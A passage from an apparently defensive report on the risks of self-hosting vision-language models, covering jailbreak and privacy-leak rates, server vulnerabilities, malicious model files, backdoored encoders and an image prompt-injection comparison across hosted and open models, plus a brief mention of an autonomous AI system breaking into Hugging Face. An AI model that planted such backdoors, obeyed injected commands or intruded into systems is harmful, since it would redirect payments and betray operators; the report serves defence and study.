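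These differences make it risky to combine figures from separate papers. FigStep's success rate was 4.2% on GPT-5 in Jia and colleagues' test and 17.3% on GPT-5.6 in Zhang and colleagues', but the tests used different questions and judges, so the increase doesn't show that OpenAI's refusals got worse. A ranking of models within one study is more informative, provided the attacker had the same access to each.

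### When the attacker controls the server

All of these rates assume that the model's refusals are intact. Anyone who controls the server can remove them, so an operator can't rely on refusals to stop an administrator or an intruder with administrator privileges. An intruder with less access may also be able to avoid the refusals if the server's API lets users download and run another model.

Someone who wants to use the model for harm could also run an altered model at home. The company's server mainly offers them free computing power and a possible route to internal documents, and the model's refusals would not protect either.

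Refusals are still useful against staff who can use the model only through a web page. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests will discourage casual misuse, and the refused requests will remain in the logs. Safety fine-tuning can strengthen this protection, as can guard models, which classify inputs or outputs as allowed or not.

### Sensitive information in photographs

Some misuse of a VLM requires no jailbreak. For example, a manager could upload job applicants' photos and ask the company's assistant to estimate their age or ethnicity, and many models would answer.

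*Safe-LLaVA* (Kim, Swetha and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRISM, a benchmark that tests whether models reveal people's age, gender, race, eye colour and body weight. The smaller version has 248 photographs, each with direct questions about these traits and general requests to describe the picture. Each direct question also has a second form that tells the model not to refuse.

Most open models almost never refused to guess a person's traits. According to a GPT-4 judge, LLaVA-1.5 answered every direct question in the small test, and InternVL3-8B refused 10% of questions about age and none about the other traits. With Gemini as the judge, InternVL3-8B's refusal rates were far higher, including 95.9% for weight. The supplement to *Safe-LLaVA* attributes much of this apparent caution to answers that the trait was hard to determine, which express uncertainty rather than refusal.

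Models hosted by large providers did not always refuse either. Gemini 2.0 Flash refused only 2.4% of the direct questions and 8.6% of those that included an instruction not to refuse. GPT-4o refused all questions of both kinds, but about 64% of its answers to requests for a general description still included at least one of the five traits. Both models are old by late 2026, and newer versions may behave differently.

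PRISM counts every mention of a trait as a leak, although some are harmless or useful. A blind user, for example, might want to know that a photograph shows an elderly man. The small test also uses pictures that make the traits obvious, such as close-ups of eyes. In a larger test with more ordinary pictures, Qwen2.5-VL mentioned a given trait in about 11% of descriptions on average, compared with 45% in the small test. Neither test measures whether a model will name the person in a photograph, so an operator would have to check that separately.

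The training data appears to be the main cause. Kim and colleagues found more than 400,000 references to gender and about 54,000 to age in the data used to train LLaVA. They removed such details, replaced answers to direct questions about the traits with refusals, and retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B. The retrained model refused every direct question in the small test and performed about as well as before on general image tasks. In open descriptions, its average rate of mentioning a trait fell from 57% to 10%.

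Telling a model to protect privacy was much less effective. In a test on 250 samples, four open models received instructions not to reveal these traits. With GPT as the judge, none refused more than 9% of the direct questions on average, while with Gemini as the judge, the best reached 30%. A company that wants to keep its assistant from profiling applicants therefore can't rely on a system prompt instruction alone.

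## Can an image or a request compromise the server itself?

An attacker can sometimes take over the computer that runs a VLM without influencing the model. Before the model can answer, the server has to accept the request, get the image, decode it into pixels and pass data between its processes. Researchers have found serious flaws at each step.

The danger to the invoice company depends on what the attacker controls. A fake supplier controls only the image file. Someone who can call the API, such as a dishonest employee or an intruder on a compromised laptop, controls the whole request, including any web address in it. Someone on the same network may also be able to connect to the ports the server's processes use to communicate with each other.

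### LLaVA's own server code

LLaVA's developers published demonstration software along with the weights. It consists of a web interface, workers that run the model, and a controller that passes requests to the workers. Two flaws in the software became public on March 20, 2025.

The first, CVE-2024-9309, is a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw in the controller. According to MITRE's *SSRF in POST /worker_generate_stream API endpoint in haotian-liu/llava* (2025), an attacker can, without logging in, use the controller's credentials to reach restricted web resources. The record rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. The other flaw, CVE-2024-12065, is in the web interface. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-12065 Detail* (2025), it lets an attacker read any file on the system. On the invoice company's server, those files could include stored scans and the payment database password. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-12065*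 (2025) rates this flaw's severity 7.5.

Neither flaw has a known fix. MITRE's record marks every version up to the latest as vulnerable to the SSRF flaw, and SentinelOne's *CVE-2024-9309* lists no official patch. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-12120* (2025) listed no corrected version for the file-reading flaw as of October 2025. Operators should therefore treat this code as unmaintained.

Both attacks have been demonstrated, and CISA considers them easy to automate. However, Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2024-9309* (2025) puts the estimated probability of exploitation below 1%, and the flaw was not in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The score of 9.3 measures how much damage an attack could do, not how likely one is.

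Most operators can avoid both flaws because the flaws are in the demonstration software, not the weights. A company that runs LLaVA through Ollama or vLLM doesn't use the controller or this web interface. The greater risk is an old test installation that somebody set up from LLaVA's own instructions and forgot to switch off.

### Images that the server downloads

In an API that follows OpenAI's format, a request can contain the web address of an image instead of the image itself, and the server then downloads the image. If the server doesn't check the address, whoever sends the request can make it connect to an internal machine.

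SSRF matters most inside a network because the model server can often reach machines that the attacker can't. The invoice company's firewall might block clerks' laptops from the payment database but allow the model server to connect. Many internal services also require no password because their administrators assume that only trusted machines can connect. On a rented cloud machine, programs can get temporary credentials for the company's cloud account from an internal address called the metadata service.

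LMDeploy, which comes from the laboratory that develops InternVL, had this flaw until version 0.12.3. Its image loader fetched any web address, including private ones. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) describes an attack on a decoy server running the vulnerable software. On April 22, 2026, 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared in GitHub's main database, an attacker began using the image loader to explore the network behind the decoy. In eight minutes, the attacker tried the metadata service, two kinds of database and an administrative function that can disconnect parts of a larger LMDeploy installation. The attacker also tested whether the server could contact an outside address.

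The attacker may have had more than 12 hours to prepare, because LMDeploy's developers had posted the advisory on their own project page three and a half days before the attack. Sysdig did not count that period because such pages are hard to search. Either way, a company that installs updates once a month would probably have been too late. The attacker went after LMDeploy even though it is much less popular than vLLM or Ollama.

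Sysdig warns that a single successful request to the metadata service could compromise the whole cloud account, but this is the worst case. Because the service returns credentials as text, software that expects an image may return only an error message. Amazon's newer version of the service also requires a token that an attacker can't obtain through this flaw. But even an error can reveal that a database is running at a given address, which helps an intruder plan the next step.

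vLLM's developers have had to fix the same problem repeatedly. OSV's *vLLM is vulnerable to Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) through `MediaConnector` class* describes the original flaw, CVE-2025-6242. The fix, in version 0.11.0, was an option that restricts downloads to a list of approved domains, so an operator has to set the list as well as install the update.

Attackers could still get round the list. As NVD's *CVE-2026-24779 Detail* explains, vLLM used one piece of software to check an address and another to download from it, and the two interpreted backslashes differently. An address could therefore pass the check as an approved site but lead to an internal machine. The fix had a similar mismatch, according to Averlon's *CVE-2026-25960*, and the developers corrected it in version 0.17.0.

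In August 2026, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-73560* (2026) described another case, in which vLLM's code for one model, MiMo-V2-Omni, downloaded images without going through the protected code and could also read files on the server. vLLM 0.26.0 fixed this. Each new model may bring its own image-handling code, so a check that works for one model may be missing for the next.

To exploit any of these flaws, an attacker has to be able to write the API request, so a fake supplier can't do it just by sending an invoice. When a clerk uploads a scan, the web interface normally sends the picture itself, so the server has nothing to download. If a web address is printed on the invoice, the image loader processes it as pixels and doesn't fetch it.

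### How a video could take over vLLM

CVE-2026-22778 combined two flaws in vLLM to let an attacker run programs on the server (remote code execution, or RCE). It affected versions from 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1, which fixed it. vLLM had more than 3 million downloads a month at the time, according to OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk*.

The attack began with a deliberately broken image. vLLM passed it to Pillow, Python's most widely used image library, which could not open it and produced an error message containing a memory address. vLLM returned the message to the sender with the address still in it.

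That address was valuable because operating systems place a program's data at random locations in memory, so an attacker who corrupts some of that memory still has to guess where everything is. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail* estimates that the leaked address cut the number of possibilities from 4 billion (roughly 2³²) to about 8 (2³). The error message therefore revealed about 29 of the 32 bits of randomness.

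Next, the attacker sent vLLM the web address of a malicious video. vLLM downloaded the video and passed it to OpenCV, a computer-vision library. vLLM's version of OpenCV included a copy of the video software FFmpeg, and Miggo's *CVE-2026-22778* traces the second flaw to FFmpeg's decoder for the JPEG 2000 format. The decoder could write more data than its allotted memory could hold, overwriting whatever was stored next to it. With the leaked memory address, the attacker could work out what to overwrite to make the server run commands.

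vLLM requires no password by default, so anyone who could connect to such a server could attack it. Setting an API key did not help. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) explains that one route, called "invocations", processed the malicious request before vLLM checked the key. An administrator could have tested the key, seen the server reject requests without it and wrongly concluded that the server was safe.

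The full attack worked only on servers running a model that accepts video. This excludes LLaVA-1.5 but includes many newer models that companies use mainly for still images, such as Qwen3-VL. An operator who never sends the model a video could easily have missed that the warning applied. Servers for image-only models could still leak the memory address, but the leak alone did not let an attacker run programs.

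The sender of a fake invoice could not have carried out this attack either, because the error message goes to whoever sent the request, and a clerk who uploads a scan doesn't ask the server to open a video. But an attacker could have done it from a compromised laptop on the same network.

When Orca Security wrote about the flaw, nobody had publicly confirmed an attack, but a detailed technical description was available. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* offers no workaround that meets the company's standards and lists three Red Hat AI products that the flaw can affect. A company that buys one of these products may be running vLLM even if it never installed anything by that name.

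### Flaws in image decoders

A flaw in an image decoder is more dangerous for the invoice company because the image file itself can contain the attack, and a clerk can trigger it by uploading the file for an ordinary reason.

Pillow 13.0.0, released on October 16, 2026, fixed several such flaws. The one that best fits this description involves FlashPix, an old image format. The Hacker News' *Critical Flaw in Python’s Popular Pillow Image Library Allows Code Execution* (2026) reports that just opening a malicious FlashPix file could run an attacker's command. Pillow identifies the format from the file's contents, so a filter that allows only names ending in ".jpg" would not stop a renamed FlashPix file.

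The attack needs an optional package called olefile, which reads the file structure used by older Microsoft Office documents. A server that only runs a VLM may not have it, but one that also processes emails and office documents might well have it for that purpose.

The other flaws depend on what the surrounding software does with the image:

| Flaw in Pillow | What has to happen | Demonstrated result |
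|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-112900 | The attacker chooses the name of an EPS file, and the program Ghostscript is installed | Runs commands |
| CVE-2026-112403 | Software makes a thumbnail of a malicious lossless JPEG | Crash |
| CVE-2026-112393 | Software saves a compressed TIFF image to memory | Crash; runs commands only with a second flaw |

Severity scores may not reflect these conditions. GitHub's record gives CVE-2026-112900 a 9.2, but Pillow's developers rate it as moderate because the attacker has to control the filename. An upload page that replaces every filename with a random one would block the attack. Many services save each upload again in a standard format before using it, which can remove unwanted content but could also trigger CVE-2026-112393. None of the Pillow flaws was known to be under attack on October 23, when The Hacker News published its account.

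HEIF and AVIF, two newer image formats, have had similar problems. iPhones save photographs in a form of HEIF by default, so a company that accepts phone pictures of receipts may need to decode it. Hacktron's *HEIF Heist* describes attacks through libheif, a common decoder for these formats. It reports that security researchers were able to run programs on Slack's and Meta's systems, and that a flaw of this kind could have let them copy OpenAI's private code repositories.

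Hosted services therefore have these flaws too, but self-hosting changes who has to fix them. When Slack updates its servers, every customer gets the fix. Hacktron's attacks also worked on GitHub Enterprise, which companies can run themselves, and each company that does so has to install the update. An operator may not know that libheif is present, since it often comes inside another image library or a ready-made software package. Libheif 1.23.2 fixes the flaws known when Hacktron published its account.

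These attacks take some effort. The researchers first had to work out which version of the decoder a service used, and some attempts succeeded only after thousands of uploads. A fraudster who emails invoices can't see how the server reacts and can't send thousands of files unnoticed. An employee with access to the upload page has a better chance. The attacks are also getting easier, because with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol the researchers got from a first test to running programs on a service in only about one to three days.

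### Images that exhaust memory or look different to the model

An attacker who only wants to stop the assistant from working can send a small image file that takes up a huge amount of memory once unpacked. At 3 bytes per pixel, a picture of 50,000 × 50,000 pixels needs 7.5 gigabytes of memory. If it is all one colour, the compressed file can be smaller than 10 megabytes. By default, Pillow raises an error for images above roughly 179 million pixels, about 20 times the pixel count of an A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch.

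vLLM's code for Nemotron-VL, a family of VLMs from NVIDIA, changed Pillow's limit for the whole program when it started. As Ferris (2026), in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*, explains, a request could then use up all of the server's memory without a login. The flaw affects versions 0.10.2 to 0.24 and has a severity of 7.5. It appears to matter only to operators who run Nemotron-VL. By the time Ferris described it in late October, vLLM had already reached version 0.30.0, so operators who updated regularly had the fix before they heard of the flaw.

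A different decoding error leaves the server running but changes the image the model receives. Photo files can record which way up the picture belongs, and some PNG files mark certain colours as transparent. GitLab's *GHSA-8jr5-v98p-w75m* (2026) reports that vLLM did not handle either correctly. A picture could reach the model sideways, or with faint or transparent parts plainly visible. An attacker might use this to hide text on an invoice from the clerk but not from the model, much as in the image-scaling attack but without shrinking the image.

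A cache can show the model the wrong picture. LMCache is an add-on for vLLM and other inference servers that stores the results of earlier processing so the server doesn't have to repeat it. Versions up to 0.4.6 identified each image by a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 possible values. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Lmcache package* warns that LMCache can confuse two images with the same code, and rates a deliberate attack as difficult.

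An accidental match may be more likely than an attack. If the codes are evenly spread, a set of about 300 different images has a 50% chance of containing two with the same code. If both are in the cache and the rest of the request matches, the assistant could answer a question about one supplier's invoice using another's.

### Messages between the server's own processes

Large installations divide the work between several processes, often on several machines. One machine might process the question and the image while another generates the answer, with a shared cache between them. These processes need to exchange data quickly, and for years their developers assumed that nothing else would connect to them.

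To send data to another process, a Python program converts it into a series of bytes, and the receiving program converts it back, a step called deserialisation. Python's usual format for this, pickle, can include instructions that run during deserialisation, so it is safe only when the receiver trusts the sender. Several inference servers accepted pickle data over unauthenticated connections through ZeroMQ, a messaging library, so anyone who could connect to the right port could run programs on the machine.

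Oligo Security named this pattern ShadowMQ after finding it in software from Meta, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Modular, and in vLLM and SGLang. In some cases, developers had copied the flawed code from one project to another. By late 2025, NVIDIA and Modular had fixed their versions, but BeyondMachines described SGLang's fixes as incomplete and listed Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project, as unpatched.

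The same mistake recurred in 2026. Orca Security found new cases in SGLang, two of which let outsiders run programs if the operator had exposed certain image-related or multi-machine features to the network. OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) records another case in ktransformers, also an inference server. LMDeploy checked that a message was of the expected type, but according to VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization*, it did so only after deserialisation, when any malicious instructions had already run. LMDeploy 0.16.0 fixed this.

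The most serious recent case was CVE-2026-105192 in LMCache, with a severity of 9.8. The security company JFrog disclosed it on October 7, 2026, before a fix was available. A single message could make the cache server run an attacker's commands, with full administrator rights in the official packages. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) reports that version 0.5.6, released nine days after the disclosure, replaced pickle with a format that can't carry instructions.

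Whether an operator was exposed depended largely on which network interfaces the cache server listened on. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) explains that LMCache normally runs either inside vLLM, without opening the port, or as a separate server that accepts connections only from the same machine. But the project's own example for Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines, made the server listen on every interface, so an administrator who copied the example would have opened the port to the rest of the network.

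vLLM itself had two flaws of this type in 2025, and they too affected only some installations. Both involved Mooncake, a system for sharing cached data between machines. Tenable's *CVE-2025-29783* (2025) describes the earlier one, which version 0.8.0 fixed. About a month later, GitLab's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025) reported a similar flaw in another part of the same code.

An invoice assistant that runs on one machine usually doesn't need any of these connections. No image or chat message can exploit them, because the attacker has to connect to the port directly. But on a network without internal barriers, an attacker can try from any laptop or printer. Ray, the framework that attackers could reach through an employee's browser, had a similar weakness because it trusted anyone who could connect.

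### Which installations need attention

The table lists the main flaws by what an attacker needs. A company that accepts images from outsiders should start with those an attacker can exploit with just a file.

| Flaw | Attacker needs | Who is exposed | Fixed in | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashPix decoding | Image file | Servers with Pillow and olefile | Pillow 13.0.0 | None known |
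| HEIF and AVIF decoding | Image file, usually many | Servers that use libheif | libheif 1.23.2 | Researchers, on live services |
| Memory exhaustion | Image file or API request | vLLM with Nemotron-VL | vLLM 0.25.0 | None reported |
| Image download in LMDeploy | API request | Any VLM on LMDeploy | LMDeploy 0.12.3 | Yes, on a decoy |
| Image download in vLLM | API request | Most VLMs on vLLM | vLLM 0.17.0, or 0.26.0 for MiMo-V2-Omni | None reported |
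| Video decoding | API request | vLLM with a model that accepts video | vLLM 0.14.1 | None confirmed in early 2026 |
| LLaVA's controller and web interface | Connection to the demonstration software | Anyone who runs that software | No known fix | Demonstrations only |
| LMCache messages | Connection to an internal port | Cache servers open to the network | LMCache 0.5.6 | None reported |

A lack of reported attacks is weak reassurance for an internal server. Sysdig learned of the LMDeploy attack because it was running a decoy on the public internet, and no outside researcher would see a similar attack on a company's private network. JFrog's advisory on LMCache also did not include a way for operators to check whether someone had already broken in.

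vLLM 0.30.0, released on September 22, 2026, is recent enough to include every vLLM fix in the table. It also fixes a flaw that let one malformed request crash servers using LMCache in its multi-process mode. Updating vLLM does not necessarily update Pillow, FFmpeg or libheif elsewhere on the machine, for example in the web interface that receives the upload first.

New flaws continue to appear. On November 26, OffSeq described a way to exhaust LMDeploy's memory without logging in. The flaw affects the component that coordinates several machines, which a small installation may not be running. Updates can also change much more than the flaws they fix. vLLM's *Release v0.28.0* lists 584 changes from 270 contributors. After installing a release like that, the invoice company would have to check that its assistant still reads totals correctly.

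## Can the downloaded model be malicious?

A downloaded model can be malicious in two ways. Its files can contain code that runs on the company's server when somebody loads the model, and attackers have uploaded many such models to Hugging Face. An attacker can also train a model to misbehave when it receives a particular signal, even if its files contain no malicious code. This is called a backdoor. Backdoors are harder to detect, and the known examples in VLMs come from research.

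### Files that run code when loaded

PyTorch, the most widely used framework for training models, traditionally saves them with pickle, the Python format that also caused the flaws in messages between server processes. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object in memory. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that some of these instructions import a Python function by name and another calls it. These functions normally rebuild the weights, but a malicious file can call one that runs operating-system commands while the model loads, before a clerk uploads any invoices. The commands have the same permissions as the account that loads the model.

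*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that in March 2025, about 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle file. More than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel were available only in that format. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default loaded pickle files in a restricted mode that allows only a short list of functions. But in a sample of 1,426 pickle-only repositories, 15.4% had a model that this mode couldn't load, and some libraries switch the mode off to keep their models working.

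A model saved as a pickle file can run malicious code when it is loaded. Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, avoids this by storing the weights as plain numbers, without code. However, publishers often leave the old pickle file next to the new one, so the operator has to make sure the server loads the safetensors file.

A repository can also contain Python code, for example to process images in a new way. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many inference servers depend on, runs this code if the operator turns on the trust_remote_code option. Some new VLMs require this option because Transformers doesn't support their design yet. Safetensors doesn't protect against this, because the code is in a separate file from the weights.

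### The 2026 flaw in Transformers

The `trust_remote_code` option in Transformers is off by default, and many companies rely on that setting to keep them safe. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection* describes CVE-2026-4372, a flaw that bypassed this protection. A model's configuration file could make Transformers download code from another repository and run it without a warning, even if the model's weights were in safetensors format.

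Pluto Security, which discovered the flaw, reports that it affects versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x on machines that also have the optional kernels package. Version 5.3.0, released on March 4, 2026, fixed it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security's range is probably more accurate, because the company traced the vulnerable code to a change in 4.56.0, but in either case the remedy is to upgrade to 5.3.0 or later.

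Hugging Face fixed the flaw within ten days of the report, but the CVE entry did not appear until May 24, 81 days after the fix. Until then, the only public notice was in the release notes, which briefly mentioned a security vulnerability but gave no severity rating. A company that updates only in response to CVEs would have stayed exposed for those 81 days.

Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions before the fix. That figure greatly overstates the exposure, because the kernels package had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. The disclosure describes a demonstration, not an attack on a real company.

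Updating Transformers to 5.3.0 doesn't remove the risk. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes a flaw in versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1, in which the library can save a repository's code before asking for permission to run it. If the operator refuses, the file stays on the disk, and a later load might run it. No patch was available on September 1. NVD's *CVE-2026-5241* records another flaw, in version 5.2.0, that let an image-matching model's configuration override the trust_remote_code setting. PyTorch's restricted mode had a similar failure in 2025. Loading an unfamiliar model is therefore best treated like running an unfamiliar program, whatever the settings.

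### Malicious files on Hugging Face

Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, built ModelShield, which loads and runs a model while recording what it does to the computer. They scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three platforms between March 25 and May 5, 2026. Of the 105,000 on Hugging Face, 41 were malicious, or about one in 2,600. They found none on the other two platforms, ModelScope and Kaggle.

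Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware, so many of the rest may have been tests or demonstrations. One of the two was disguised as a Qwen2 model and gave an attacker remote control of the machine that loaded it. It had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times, and none of the platform's scanners had flagged it. Its size was suspicious, because the file was only 10.2 kilobytes and the weights should have taken up about 300 megabytes. By August 19, Ali and Case had scanned another 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, two of which they classed as real-world malware.

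Four scanners that inspect files without running them detected between 29% and 93% of the 41 malicious models that ModelShield had caught. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, detected 56%. ModelShield's own score of 100% means little, because the test included only models it had caught. In a fairer test on 10,000 models, the other scanners together flagged 565, of which eight proved malicious. ModelShield caught five of the eight. An operator who ran all the other scanners would have had to investigate about 70 false alarms for every malicious model.

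Attackers can also persuade people to run the code themselves. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated an OpenAI release, copied its description almost word for word, and included a script that installed password-stealing malware on Windows computers. The page showed more than 200,000 downloads, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that somebody had almost certainly inflated the figures. A high download count is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe.

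### How an attacker plants a backdoor

To plant a backdoor, an attacker takes a working model and trains it further on a mixture of ordinary and altered examples. The altered images contain a trigger, such as a small pattern in one corner, and the answers paired with them contain whatever the attacker wants the model to write. *FreqDoor* (2026) defines the goal by two conditions, which in simplified form are:

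F′(x, q) ≈ F(x, q) and F′(x*, q) = y*

Here F is the original model, F′ the backdoored one, x an ordinary image, q the question, x* the same image with the trigger, and y* the attacker's answer. An ordinary accuracy test checks only the first condition, because its images don't contain the trigger. Trying triggers at random is impractical, because a 20 × 20 pixel pattern has 1,200 colour values, which allows about 10²⁸⁹⁰ different patterns.

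Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2024) showed in *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* that an attacker can plant a backdoor without the model's original training data. They used 3,000 public image-and-text pairs from a different dataset, plus a copy of each pair with a 20 × 20 pixel trigger added to the image and a fixed phrase inserted into the text. Part of the training kept the model's answers to ordinary images close to the original model's. The table shows results for BLIP-2. The caption scores measure similarity to captions written by people and can exceed 100.

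| Test | Original model's score | Backdoored model's score, no trigger | Attacker's phrase appears, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, Flickr8k | 113.5 | 115.0 | 99.9% |
| Captions, COCO | 134.7 | 135.1 | 99.8% |
| Questions, OK-VQA | 45.0 | 39.4 | 97.7% |
| Questions, VQAv2 | 66.1 | 60.9 | 98.3% |

Captioning tests would not have revealed the backdoor, since the model's captioning scores rose slightly. Its question-answering scores fell by more than five points, which an operator might notice by running the same test on the original model. But harmless retraining can cause a similar drop, so the drop alone wouldn't prove that the model has a backdoor.

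Lyu and colleagues also tried two existing defences, and the attack still succeeded 99.9% of the time. One detected only 3.57% of the altered examples. Both defences try to separate altered examples from clean ones, but an operator who has downloaded only the finished model usually doesn't have the attacker's examples to check.

### One vision encoder in many models

Training a good vision encoder is expensive, so many developers reuse a public one. LLaVA uses CLIP, for example, and MiniGPT-4 uses an encoder called EVA. Any VLM built on a backdoored copy of a public encoder could inherit the backdoor.

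Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, tested this with CLIP and EVA. Both are self-supervised encoders, which learn from large image collections without hand-written labels. They retrained each encoder on 5,000 images to treat any picture containing a faint trigger pattern as if it were one particular target picture, such as a cat on a carpet. The pattern changed each colour value by at most 8 out of 255. They didn't retrain the language models.

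LLaVA then described the target picture in 100% of cases when the trigger was present. A faint pattern calculated for the unaltered CLIP encoder, under the same limit, made LLaVA do so in only 10% to 53% of cases, depending on the dataset. Without the trigger, LLaVA's scores on eight tests fell by an average of 1.4 points. The backdoor also worked every time in the larger LLaVA-13B, with no further training, because that model uses the same encoder.

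DECREE, a specialised detector, missed the backdoor. It flags an encoder if its score is below 0.1, but the two backdoored encoders scored 0.220 and 0.498, close to the scores of clean encoders. DECREE did detect an older type of backdoor in both encoders.

For the invoice company, such a backdoor could make the assistant misread any page that carries the trigger. The tests counted a caption as a success if it mentioned the main subject of the target picture, so they don't show whether an attacker could make the model read out a specific account number. They also kept the encoders frozen, and a developer who trains the encoder further might weaken the backdoor.

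A model with a clean vision encoder can still be attacked through images. *Under the Skin* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) tested VLMs whose language model already had a backdoor triggered by a word in the user's question. An attacker who knows the trigger word and has the weights can calculate small pixel changes that make part of an image produce nearly the same vector as that word. The image can then activate the backdoor even if the user never types the word. The attack worked on versions of LLaVA, InternVL, Qwen-VL and Gemma.

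The researchers in all of these studies worked with their own copies of the models, and none reported finding a backdoored VLM that an attacker had published. This is only mildly reassuring, because few people are looking. The scanners that found the malicious files search for harmful code, and a backdoored model in safetensors format contains none.

### What an operator can check

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can't detect |
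|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Imitations and unofficial versions | A stolen account, or a developer who made or inherited a backdoor |
| Hash (a file's digital fingerprint) | A file that differs from the one the developer published | Anything wrong with the developer's own file |
| File format | Pickle files | Malicious code elsewhere in the repository, or a backdoor |
| Malware scan | Known dangerous functions | Well-disguised code, or a backdoor |
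| Loading in isolation | Attempts to read passwords or contact outside machines | Code that waits for a certain date or input, or a backdoor |

Where a hash comes from affects whether it can reveal tampering. In July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models. If an intruder did replace a model there, a hash shown on the same site might change with it. A hash from the developer's own website, or one the company recorded earlier, would expose the replacement. Signed uploads prove who published a file, but not that it is safe.

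A company should save the exact version of the model it checked, including the configuration and code, because a publisher can change a repository later. Hugging Face scans every file at each upload, but its documentation warns that the pickle scan is not foolproof.

To test the model in isolation, the operator loads it on a machine with no internet access, passwords or company data. The test has to include images and questions, because 19 of the 41 malicious models Ali and Case found did nothing harmful until somebody used them.

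None of these checks examines what the model has learned. An operator can reduce the risk of a backdoor by downloading from the original developer instead of using one of the many modified versions. If a modified version supposedly keeps the original vision encoder, the operator can compare the two encoders' weights. Any unexplained difference is a reason to reject the model. This comparison would expose an encoder altered by Liu and Zhang's method, but it is harder if the model has been compressed, because compression also changes the weights.

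### Trusting a hosted provider instead

A company that uses a hosted VLM doesn't load the model's files on its own machines, so it avoids the risk of malicious code in them. The model could still have a backdoor, either planted by the provider's staff or introduced through training data or a reused component. The company can't compare the weights with a known original or search them for signs of tampering. It can test the model only by sending it images and reading the answers.

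Access to the weights gives an operator only limited help in finding a backdoor, because the available detectors can miss a well-made one. An operator who downloads Qwen3-VL directly from Alibaba has to trust Alibaba's training much as a ChatGPT user has to trust OpenAI's. Downloading a modified version from an unknown account means also trusting whoever modified it.

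## How do injection rates compare with those of hosted frontier models?

When an attacker adapts the attack to the model, open-weight VLMs obey commands hidden in images more often than the most resistant hosted models. But some hosted models are only slightly more resistant than the open ones, and the size of the gap depends on how much effort the attacker makes. Chen, Tsai and colleagues' *Repeat-After-Me* provides the closest direct comparison, testing one attack on three hosted and three open-weight models. Most other comparisons use typed text, and in several of them an open model resisted injection better than a hosted one.

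### One attack on six models

The hosted models were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The open-weight models had 27 to 38 billion parameters, so they need more hardware than Qwen3-VL-8B. Each of the two main scenarios used 100 document images, and the user asked a specific question about each one. The attacker could only add a line of text to the image and did not know the operator's standing instructions.

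In the first scenario, the model could use a tool but was told to do so only if the user's request required it. The attack succeeded if the model called the tool in the correct format with exactly the details the attacker wanted. At the invoice company, the model would have to request a change to the right supplier's record and enter the attacker's account number without a single wrong digit.

In the second scenario, the standing instructions contained personal details about an invented user, such as health conditions, and told the model to keep them private. An attack counted as successful if the answer included the detail the attacker wanted. Both definitions of success are much stricter than counting changed answers. In Liu and Lao's pixel attacks, for example, nearly every answer from Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed, but fewer than 1% contained any of the attacker's content.

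The attack gives the model the beginning of the answer the attacker wants and relies on the model to continue it, rather than trying to talk the model out of the user's task. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 32 versions of the injected line in each round. A judge model scored the target's responses, and the best version became the starting point for the next round. The search ran for up to 50 rounds, or 1,600 tries, per document.

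| Model | Weights | Attacker's tool call | Private detail revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 47% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 47% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 85% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Open | 100% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | Open | 85% | 82% |

The tool-call rates average 60% for the hosted models and 94% for the open ones. Most of that difference comes from Claude and GPT-5.5, since Gemini did no better than InternVL. The hosted models had no advantage on private details, where InternVL had the lowest rate of all six models.

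The tool-call results matter more to the invoice company because a tool call can redirect a payment. A company with write-enabled tools would therefore gain some protection by switching from one of these open models to Claude or GPT-5.5, but an attack that succeeds on 47% of documents is still a serious risk.

Each rate comes from only 100 documents, so it has a sizeable margin of error. The usual 95% range for a rate p measured on n cases is:

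p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The 95% confidence interval for 47 successes in 100 is about 37% to 57%, so the matching results for Claude and GPT-5.5 don't show that the two are equally resistant. The difference between 47% and Qwen3-VL-32B's 100% is much too large to be due to chance. The interval accounts only for chance variation in which documents were tested. A more skilled attacker, or one with more tries, could have a success rate above it.

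### How effort changes the gap

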